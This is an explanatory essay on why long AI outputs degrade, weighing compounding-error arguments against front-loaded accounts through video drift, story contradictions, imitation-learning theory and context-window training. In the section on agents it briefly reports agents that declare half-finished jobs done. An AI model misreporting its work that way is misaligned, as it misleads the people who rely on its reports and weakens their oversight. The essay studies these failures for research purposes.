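# Do Long AI Outputs Fail Through Compounding Errors, or Is Length Cheap Once Coherence Is Learned?

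## Two accounts of why long outputs are hard

Long-horizon coherence is the ability of an AI system to stay consistent with one goal, plan, story or scene over a long output or series of actions. AI systems now generate video for minutes at a time, write stories of ten thousand words and do software work that would take a person a day. In each of these fields, quality tends to fall as length grows, and researchers disagree about why. On the compounding account, small errors at each step accumulate, so success falls steeply with length. On the front-loaded account, a system learns most of what is difficult from short stretches, and extra length adds little difficulty after that. The two accounts lead to different forecasts of how long AI systems will soon be able to work alone.

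The failure is easiest to see in video. Many systems generate long videos in chunks, each continuing from the ones before. *LongForcing* (2026), by a team at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, reports that when such a system runs far past the length of its training clips, the picture deteriorates, motion becomes inconsistent and objects gradually lose their identity. In bad cases, according to *ABot-World-0* (2026), motion stalls and the video collapses into a still frame. Researchers call this gradual loss of quality or consistency "drift."

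Long text fails less visibly, because the prose can stay fluent while the facts change. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked language models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model search them for contradictions. In one story, a patient was named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), produced about 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, while several others produced more than one. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. Such counts become less reliable for very long texts. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) notes that when an automated judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story's length, because it cannot list them all.

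The third case is the AI agent, a language model that takes actions such as running code or searching the web. It does this through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, retries and checks. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal. People often step in before such a failure becomes final. In OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, September 2026).

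### Steps, rollouts and errors

Any claim about length needs a unit. That unit, or step, can be a token (a word or part of a word), a video frame or chunk, an agent action, or a minute of human work. An error rate of 1% per token is very different from one of 1% per action, since an agent may write hundreds of tokens for a single action.

Most of these systems are autoregressive, meaning they produce an output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. During a rollout, the model continues from its own earlier output. During training, however, it usually learns to predict the next piece from real histories, such as text that people wrote. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) explains that in text, one wrong token leaves the model with an input unlike those in its training set, and the following predictions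 can amplify the error. *Clean Forcing* (2026) gives the same explanation for drift in video.

Whether a run can recover from a mistake matters as much as how often mistakes occur. An absorbing error is one the run cannot recover from, such as deleting the only copy of a file the agent needs. A recoverable error is one the agent can detect and fix in a later step, such as a bug that a test exposes. The same mistake can be either kind depending on the harness, because a backup or an automatic test makes some otherwise absorbing errors recoverable.

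### LeCun's argument

The best-known statement of the compounding account comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta. LeCun presented it in March 2023 at a debate, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, with a slide that called autoregressive language models "doomed". The argument returns in a lecture at Harvard a year later. There, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defined e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

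(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun held that this was not fixable without a major redesign, and proposed systems that search for a sequence of actions that best meets an explicit objective.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The formula also gives the length at which success falls to one half. Set (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.5), and therefore

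n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e).

For small error rates, the length at which half of runs succeed is about 0.69 divided by e, which is 69 steps at 1% error and 693 at 0.1%. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which four runs in five succeed.

| Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
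| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The same arithmetic looks hopeful when read down the columns. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the reachable length ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* against the view that progress in language models is slowing. Each halving of the error rate, say from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, doubles the reachable length. Accuracy per step rises by half a point, then by a quarter of a point, so the gains look smaller while the length grows exponentially.

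So compounding alone is not a reason for pessimism. LeCun starts from the same formula as Sinha and colleagues, but they disagree about how far e can fall. A floor on e would set a maximum useful length, but there is no such maximum if developers can keep halving e. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives one kind of theoretical limit on what any model can achieve on a generative task, but such a limit may be well above the lengths anyone needs.

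The error rate can already be low when "error" means a contradiction. In *Lost in Stories*, GPT-5 made 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one every 90,000 words. If that rate held at any length and the judge missed nothing, half of its stories would still be free of contradictions at around 60,000 words. Even that overstates the damage, since one contradiction does not ruin a story and the next chapter may be sound.

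*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions the formula depends on: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and no error is recoverable. In a 2024 interview recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along. Miranda suggests instead a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. That chance can be substantial when a checker, such as the software that verifies formal proofs, rejects bad steps.

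A commenter in an early LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, objected that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true, so unfamiliar text has not necessarily left the set of correct answers. Exposure bias makes unfamiliar inputs likely in a long rollout, but it takes a further argument to show that the model handles them badly.

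These objections suggest that the formula underestimates accuracy on long outputs, but it can also overestimate it. In repetitive tasks with a single right answer, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would allow, because earlier steps raised the error rate of later ones. An independent, constant e is best treated as a baseline, since real systems can do better or worse than it predicts.

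### The front-loaded account

The front-loaded account has no standard statement comparable to LeCun's slide. It combines several results and conjectures, and it contains two claims that people often treat as one. The training claim is that skill a model learns on short stretches carries over to long ones, so developers need little extra training to extend the length. The running claim is that the risk of failure is concentrated early in the run or in a few decisions, so most of the remaining steps add almost no risk.

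Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) cautiously support the training claim in *Timelines Forecast*, which tried to predict when AI would match the best human programmers. They thought it possible that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, because "long-horizon reasoning easily generalizes from short to long time horizons". They drew on the impression that for people, too, the step from one month to two is smaller than the step from one day to two, but added that this might not transfer to AI. Lifland gave a 45% probability that growth in task length accelerates in this way, and Jurkovic gave 40%.

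John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had offered a similar conjecture a year earlier. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for ten years ahead, and that models might go through "phase transitions" after which they could handle much longer tasks. His conjecture was much weaker than the claim that length adds no difficulty, because he also expected longer tasks to require more intelligence and to cost more to train. He wanted to train models directly on long projects, since most training data at the time covered single steps.

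Research on video generation offers some support for the training claim and a warning about it. A little training aimed at the right weakness appears to improve long outputs considerably. The LongForcing team trained a model on clips of 81 or 121 frames, then added a final stage in which the model generated 321 frames at a time and a second model, able to judge the whole stretch, corrected it. This stage took 1,000 training steps on eight processors. In one comparison, it raised a score for following the user's controls over 60-second rollouts by 23.9 points. The team also sampled rollouts of up to 24 hours but checked the longest ones only by eye. *Clean Forcing* reduced drift at least as much as full retraining did, using at most 340 clips and no real video.

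*LongForcing* proves that a model's success on short windows does not determine how it performs over a long run. Suppose a character in a red or a blue coat leaves a room and returns a minute later. One video model always keeps the coat the same color, and another always changes it. The two models look identical if they are judged only on ten-second windows, because no window contains both appearances. Short-range skill can carry over when a long task repeats the same demands, but a model cannot learn from short clips a skill that only the long task requires, such as remembering the coat.

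A fair test of the training claim must therefore separate length from difficulty. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with tasks that have the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require.

For the running claim the fullest source is Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, who divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens carry the facts, the logical turns and the references to distant text. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and become easier to predict as context builds up. With k key tokens among n, the probability of a correct output is roughly

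(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. If e_non is close to zero, everything depends on how k grows. Should a long argument need only a fixed number of key decisions, reliability would stop falling once the model had made them. If k grew with the logarithm of n, success would fall as a power of length, far more gently than an exponential.

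There is little evidence for that step. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but a constant 9% share still gives exponential decay. At a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain 90 key tokens and succeed about 40% of the time. The simple formula gives 0.004%, but doubling the length would still square the probability. The decay slows only if the share of key tokens shrinks as the text grows, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. They describe their framework as a synthesis, and nobody had yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

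### Task length, context length and memory

Chen and colleagues separate three things that discussions of long-horizon coherence often mix up: the task's horizon, the model's context length, and the whole system's long-term memory. The horizon is the number of actions or decisions the task requires. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Long-term memory concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

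Horizon, context and long-term memory can vary independently. An agent can complete a task of a thousand actions with a short context if its harness keeps summarising what has happened. A model with a huge context has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing, and an assistant that remembers a user's preferences may never face a long task. *Reasoning Cache* makes use of the difference between horizon and context. Its models summarise their reasoning as they go and continue from the summary, which lets them work at lengths ten times those in their training.

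How much working time fits in a context window also depends on how the system records its work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that one million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer use, while some 40 million tokens of text and audio might hold several months of work experience. A larger context window therefore does not necessarily allow a longer task.

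The distinction affects how to read a failure. An agent that forgets an instruction after three hours may have lost it from its context, and better storage would fix that without changing the error rate of its individual decisions. Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish. Agent results also usually give length in human working time, which combines all these factors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when an agent is predicted to succeed at it half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

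### What each account predicts

The table lists the training claim and the running claim separately because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. "Scale" means larger models and more training.

| | Compounding account | Front-loaded account: training claim | Front-loaded account: running claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against length | Falls exponentially at a constant error rate | No fixed curve; success on short tasks carries over to longer ones of the same kind | Drops early or at key decisions, then levels off |
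| Training cost against length | Ten times the length needs a tenfold lower error rate, at whatever that costs | Rises little once the model has the skill | No direct prediction |
| Position of failures | Same chance at every step for runs still going | No direct prediction | Early, or at a few decisions anywhere in the run |
| Effect of scale | Stretches the curve without changing its shape | Helps short-range skill carry further | Raises the level at which success settles, if key decisions improve |

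For the row on the position of failures, the relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a run fails in the next stretch given that it hasn't failed so far. The running claim requires this rate to fall. Many early failures are not evidence for the claim, because even under a constant error rate, more runs fail in the first hundred steps than in the second hundred, when fewer runs are still going.

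Each account can be right about part of the same system. A model might learn a rule from short examples and apply it at any length, consistent with the training claim, while still making an error in one step out of a thousand, so that its chance of success decays exponentially with length. Conversely, a task may depend on two or three decisions that a model can learn to make only by completing long projects.

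Even for a single agent, the main cause of failure can change with task length. Suppose an agent chooses a hopeless approach at the start of 20% of runs, and otherwise has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from. It completes 72% of 100-step tasks, and bad starts cause nearly three quarters of its failures. It completes only 11% of 2,000-step tasks, and bad starts cause less than a quarter of those failures. Someone who tested this agent only on short tasks would conclude that most of the risk was at the start, and would badly overestimate its performance on long ones.

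## What the mathematics says about compounding and recovery

In LeCun's formula, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, whatever comes after it. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, gives a fuller account of what happens after a mistake. Language modelling is a special case of imitation learning in which the experts are the people who wrote the training text, each token is an action, and the text so far is the situation in which the model acts.

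### Why the cost of copying can grow with the square of the length

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning. A model sees recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Suppose it chooses wrongly in a share ε of the situations the expert met. If mistakes had no after-effects, a run of T actions would contain about Tε of them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can instead grow with the square of T. When each action costs between 0 and 1, the cloned system's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

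T² × ε

The square comes from exposure bias. A cloned driver that drifts toward the edge of the road sees a view that isn't in the recordings, because the expert stayed in the lane. It may then make mistakes there and at every later step. The chance of a first mistake during a run is about Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

This bound is tight, because mistakes do grow quadratically in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for the number of mistakes fits a task with two possible outputs, where one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. With ε at 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly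 quadruples the number of mistakes. If each slip affected only its own step, there would be 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes. The growth slows on longer runs, and the share of wrong steps levels off at half.

The quadratic result and LeCun's exponential can describe the same process. If the first error ruins every later step, the chance of a clean run is (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the expected number of ruined steps is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small. Both results therefore depend on the model rarely or never recovering from an error.

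### Learning to recover

Behavior cloning gives a model few examples of recovery because the expert makes few mistakes to recover from. Ross and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a model on recordings of the expert, then lets the model act by itself. The expert labels each situation the model reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the existing data, retrains the model on the combined data, and repeats the process. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., it outperformed earlier methods.

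The guarantee for DAgger depends on a quantity u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a model that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most

u × T × ε

Ross and colleagues prove this by imagining that the model acts for the first part of a run and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes the result worse only if the model and the expert choose differently at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up all T steps gives the bound.

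If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, as when a driver drifts on a wide, empty road, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to length. Researchers call this property recoverability. If one mistake can be fatal, as at a cliff edge, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can teach a model to recover from mistakes, but only where the task makes recovery possible.

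The two bounds also use different error rates. In the cloning bound, ε covers only situations the expert encountered, while in the DAgger bound it covers whatever situations the model encounters, including those caused by its own mistakes. A small model may handle the first set well and the second badly. DAgger also takes a lot of work, because someone has to label those situations. For a language model, that could mean asking people to continue thousands of flawed drafts. *LongForcing* uses a broadly similar method in its final training stage, but a second video model provides the corrections.

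### A run with two states

The two-state model that Miranda suggested shows how much recovery can change. Suppose a run that is on track has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and a run that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back. In the long run, slips and recoveries must balance, so the share of steps off track is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 9.1%

A run that starts on track approaches this level quickly, because the remaining gap shrinks by 11% at every step. Without recovery, the same slip rate eventually leaves almost every run off track.

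| Steps completed | Chance of being off track, 10% recovery | Chance of being off track, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 9.1% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 9.1% | 99.3% |

After ten steps the two systems are hard to tell apart, so a short test would say little about how either behaves at 500.

How much recovery helps also depends on what counts as success. It doesn't help if every step must be right, as when each step is an irreversible payment, because both systems have the same 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If the work only has to be right at the end, the recovering system succeeds about 91% of the time at any length beyond the first few dozen steps.

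Real tasks usually mix the two kinds of error. Suppose that one slip in a hundred is permanent and the rest are recoverable as before. The success rate then decays exponentially, but half of the runs avoid a permanent error for about 7,600 steps, compared with 69 if every slip were permanent. Over long runs, the e in LeCun's formula should therefore be the rate of permanent errors, which may be far below the rate of visible mistakes.

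The example assumes that the chance of recovery stays the same however long a run has been off track. Self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors once its context contains its own errors, would lower that chance. If it fell to 1%, half of all steps would be off track.

### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Older theory suggested that behavior cloning needs many more demonstrations to avoid errors as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on length.

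Their result concerns cloning with log loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The model picks its policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a class of candidates Π. This class must contain the expert's own policy. The total score for a run must also lie between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the run is. A task marked only as right or wrong at the end meets this condition with R equal to 1. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected score after N demonstrations falls short of the expert's by at most

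8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / N

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear.

The older analysis multiplied the error at a typical step by the length of the run. Foster and colleagues instead analyze whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities, so the policy with the lowest total log loss is the one that makes the complete recordings most likely. Choosing that policy limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The model and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. After they disagree, the model can lose at most R, however badly it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

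This is consistent with LeCun's arithmetic, but his formula holds the error rate per step, e, constant as length grows. Here, if the chance of any departure stays the same while the run becomes ten times longer, e must have fallen roughly tenfold. It can fall because each demonstration is also ten times longer and contains ten times as many examples of the same rule.

For that to happen, the model has to use the same rule at every step, which Foster and colleagues call parameter sharing. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do this because they use the same weights to produce every token. Without parameter sharing, the model must learn a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues set out four cases, listed here with how far the model's score can fall below the expert's, leaving out constants.

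| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total score stays within a fixed range R | R × log\|Π\| / N | T × R × log\|Π₁\| / N |
| Up to one point per step, so R = T | T × log\|Π\| / N | T² × log\|Π₁\| / N |

Here |Π₁| is the number of candidate rules for a single step. The old quadratic result still holds in the bottom right cell. In the bottom left cell, the shortfall grows with T because a longer task has more points to lose.

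The difference can be large, for example on a pass-or-fail task where the model must come within ten percentage points of the expert with 95% confidence. With 1,000 candidate policies that each use one shared rule for all steps, the bound is about 850 demonstrations whether the task has 50 steps or 500. If each step has its own 1,000 candidates, the bound is about 28,000 demonstrations at 50 steps and 277,000 at 500.

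Parameter sharing is the part of this theory closest to the front-loaded account's claim about training. The term log|Π| measures how much there is to learn. If every step uses the same rule, this amount stays fixed as the task gets longer, and practice at step 3 also improves step 300. The amount grows with length if each step has its own rule.

But the theorem supports only part of the training claim. It assumes demonstrations as long as the runs on which the model is judged, so the number of recorded steps rises with T even when the number of demonstrations does not. It gives no guarantee for a model that trains on runs of 50 steps and then has to complete 500. Even with shared weights, a longer task may also require a more complicated rule, rather than more repetitions of the rule for a short task.

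### The experiments with walking, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training one neural network as the expert and a second as the imitator. The second had the same architecture but fresh weights, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, and rescaled the scores to a common range. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the imitator's and the expert's scores hardly changed with length in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more data.

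In the language experiment, a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order. Here, by contrast, the model's shortfall grew as the required completion became longer, with the number of demonstrations fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since longer strings can require the model to track more open brackets. As a rough check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, which rose with length. This measure rose much less in a simple driving task, where performance fell only slightly with length.

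That explanation is plausible, but weight size is an indirect measure of difficulty. The bracket result also shows that the favorable case can easily fail to apply, even when the weights are shared and the imitator has the right architecture. Walking for longer mostly means repeating the same movements, but a long program or proof may contain dependencies that a short one lacks.

In both Walker2d and the driving task, an older loss based on squared error performed about as well as log loss, so the experiments don't show that log loss made the difference.

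Human writers also differ from these experts because two good writers, or the same writer on two occasions, will continue a sentence differently. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for variable experts. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. If the total score has a fixed range, the shortfall still does not depend explicitly on length. If each step can earn up to one point, however, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. A condition like recoverability reduces this to linear growth.

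Foster and colleagues show that when the policy class contains the expert and all steps share one rule, consulting the expert, as DAgger does, cannot improve the dependence on length for policy classes in general. It can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair.

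### When no available model matches the truth

The assumption least likely to hold for language models is that the model class contains the expert. No network of limited size exactly reproduces the process that generated the internet's text. The same problem, which statisticians call misspecification, arises when a small model learns from a larger one or when a robot cannot see everything its human demonstrator saw.

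Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what misspecification does to long sequences. They compare the distribution of whole sequences from a model with the true distribution, using squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical and has a fixed maximum. Suppose the best model in the class is at distance d from the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which next-token prediction with log loss settles on a worse model, at a distance of order

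d × T

until it nears the maximum. A best possible distance of 0.0001 could become something like 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, and collecting more data would not fix it.

The likely cause is that log loss has no upper limit when a model gives almost no probability to something that then occurs. A model that is nearly perfect but very wrong about a few sequences can therefore have a higher training loss than one that is slightly wrong at every token, even though the second model's small errors accumulate over a long output.

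Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better training method, the ρ-estimator, can avoid this problem in principle. It compares candidate models on whole sequences with a bounded penalty, and its error does not grow with length in this way. But it requires a calculation that is impractical for large classes of model. The paper also proves that methods that add up a separate loss at each token cannot avoid growth in proportion to T in the worst case.

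Other efficient methods probably can't remove the problem entirely either. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple family of models with fixed features and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of T. Their result does not rule out growth with the square root of T. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they give an efficient algorithm that learns in chunks of K tokens, for any fixed K, and reduces the factor from T to about T/K.

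These are worst-case results, and some of the cases are far from practice. The proof of the barrier for token-by-token losses uses a separate rule for each step and a best model whose distance from the truth is only 2⁻ᵀ. Log loss avoids the amplification entirely under a stricter measure of mismatch. Rohatgi and colleagues also question whether their notion of misspecification is meaningful for language-model training. The theory therefore shows that next-token training can amplify errors as outputs get longer, but not how much it does so in current models.

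Still, misspecification brings back something close to the constant error rate e of the compounding account. Under LeCun's formula, too, the chance of failure grows roughly in proportion to length while it is small. More data keeps reducing the error if the model class contains the truth. Otherwise it eventually stops helping, and further progress requires a better class of models or a different training method. The lowest e that one size of model can reach may not be the limit for the next size.

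### How many decisions really matter

In the key-token model of Arbuzov and colleagues, reliability depends on how the number of key tokens k grows with the total length n. They consider logarithmic growth, square-root growth, and saturation, where k stops growing at some maximum for the task. With square-root growth, success falls faster than in the logarithmic case but more slowly than exponentially. In support of saturation, they argue that even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of facts and critical decisions.

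The table compares these regimes with a fixed share of key tokens. Each row starts with a 1,000-token text containing 90 key tokens, with a 1% error rate on each key token and no errors elsewhere.

| Growth in key tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the text | 40% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Square root of length | 40% | 5.7% | 0.01% |
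| Logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Saturates at 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All four regimes agree at 1,000 tokens and differ enormously at 100,000, so measuring the share of key tokens at a single length cannot show which one applies. Researchers would need to measure k at several lengths of the same kind of task. Arbuzov and colleagues did not have joint measurements of k and the error rates, so they describe their regimes as arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves.

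The one result cited as evidence for saturation is that a method called anchor compression cuts the stored context by 99% with an accuracy loss of less than 1.5%. This is weak support, because the remaining 1% can still grow in proportion to the text. Compression also shows how much a model needs to keep from what it has read, which may be quite different from how many decisions it must get right while writing.

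Errors on ordinary tokens can also keep reliability from leveling off. An error rate of one in 100,000 on those tokens would cut success at 100,000 tokens from 40% to about 15%. For reliability to level off, this rate must keep falling fast enough as the text grows. If it fell only in inverse proportion to a token's position, success would still decline as a power of length.

The key-token model also does not explicitly account for recovery. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that after an error on a key token, the text may continue fluently from the wrong commitment. A detective story that names the wrong murderer in chapter three can stay consistent with that mistake for the rest of the book. Such an error is absorbing unless something prompts the model to go back. A better estimate would therefore count only the key errors that go unrepaired.

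### A theorem of inevitable collapse

A 2026 theorem points in the opposite direction. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that even a simple task with no branching choices becomes unstable if a model works through it in one long run. Liao defines the "decision advantage" ρ as the probability that the correct conclusion holds, given the model's internal state, minus the probability that it does not. By the theorem, after L steps this advantage is at most

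ρ₀ × ηᴸ

where ρ₀ is its starting value and η is a number below 1. The advantage therefore drops below any chosen threshold after a critical length. With η at 0.99, a starting advantage of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, that length is about 229 steps.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on η being below 1, a property called contraction. Under contraction, two runs in different states become harder to tell apart at every step, by at least a fixed proportion. Exponential decay then follows in a line or two. Liao lists conditions that make contraction seem reasonable, such as limited memory and noise at every step, but states that the assumption "is not derived here".

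The two-state example shows that a system can contract without failing. If one run starts on track and another starts off track, the gap between their chances of being on track shrinks to 0.89 of its size with each step, so the system contracts. Putting 0.89 into Liao's formula gives a critical length of about 20 steps. Yet both runs settle at a 91% chance of being on track, and they become indistinguishable because the bad start gets repaired.

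Contraction destroys information about how a run began. This causes failure when the task depends on an early fact that the model cannot look up, such as the color of the coat in the *LongForcing* example. Liao's theorem is best understood as a result about this kind of memory. It does not show that a system must lose its ability to act correctly from its current state.

Even as a result about memory, the theorem fits many language models poorly. In the setting that Rohatgi and colleagues analyze, the model's situation at each step includes every earlier token. Two texts that begin differently therefore remain different however long they get, so η equals 1 and the theorem predicts no decay. Contraction is more plausible once the text overflows the context window, or if the model makes poor use of distant tokens. Determining whether contraction holds for a particular model, and with what value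 of η, requires measurement.

Liao reports that performance drops suddenly in synthetic tasks and in TextWorld, a text adventure game environment, and presents these drops as consistent with the theorem. Other causes, such as a full context window or a single difficult decision, could produce the same pattern.

The theorem also assumes there is no backtracking, resetting or outside information that could correct the model. Agents often have all of these through their harness. Liao accepts that long reasoning is possible with such help, and recommends dividing it into segments shorter than the critical length and consolidating the results between segments. Errors can then compound across the handovers between segments. A task of 1,000 steps in segments of 50 has 19 handovers. If each handover has a 1% chance of losing something essential, and the segments themselves are reliable, the task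 succeeds about 83% of the time. With a 1% risk at every step, it would succeed about 0.004% of the time.

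## Training experiments: does skill learned on short sequences carry to long ones?

The theorem of Foster and colleagues applies when training examples are as long as the test runs. Developers can rarely arrange that, because good recordings of long tasks are scarce and long sequences take more compute to process. They usually train on short sequences first, then add a smaller amount of long ones. The amount of long data they add is a fairly direct test of the front-loaded account's training claim, and it differs greatly between reading a long text, writing one and acting over many steps.

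### How developers extend a context window

Many language models start training on sequences of only 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the computation required grows with the square of the sequence length. To extend the context window, developers change how the model represents positions and then continue pretraining on longer sequences.

The usual representation is rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model splits a token's internal vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. In a vector of d numbers, pair i of the token at position m turns by

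m × b^(−2i/d)

where b is a constant called the base frequency. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the comparison depends on how far apart they are. With a low b, the comparison scores become weak at long distances. A higher b slows the rotation and weakens this decay.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, showed that training on longer sequences is not enough. With the original encoding, Llama 2, a Meta model with a window of 4,096 tokens, could not use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. Raising b from 10,000 to 500,000 let it retrieve the first sentence of inputs up to 32,768 tokens long. Yet on long passages from books, the two versions differed by only about 4% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.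 A model can therefore predict a long text almost as well as a better model while being unable to retrieve something from the beginning.

Xiong and colleagues trained their final models on a further 400 billion tokens, about a fifth of the two trillion used in Llama 2's original pretraining. To test how late the long sequences could be introduced, they also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 32,768 tokens throughout, and others that started with sequences of 4,096 tokens and switched to the longer ones after 20%, 40% or 80% of the training. All were trained on the same number of tokens. Switching at 80% took 40% less computation than using long sequences throughout, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text slightly better than the full-length one. On four tests with long documents, it did as well or slightly better on two and worse on the other two, by up to 3.6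 points.

Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long texts from Llama 2's data and continued training the model on long sequences made from the rest. The model still made most of its gains on long-document tests. They concluded that the quality of the data mattered more than the length of the texts in it. This result favors the training claim more than any other result on context length.

### How many tokens an extension takes

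Later projects often trained on fewer tokens. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, used 20 billion tokens at a maximum length of 64,000 and another 20 billion at 512,000. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, list *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) among the studies that needed relatively little further training. They add that some leading models have used on the order of a trillion tokens.

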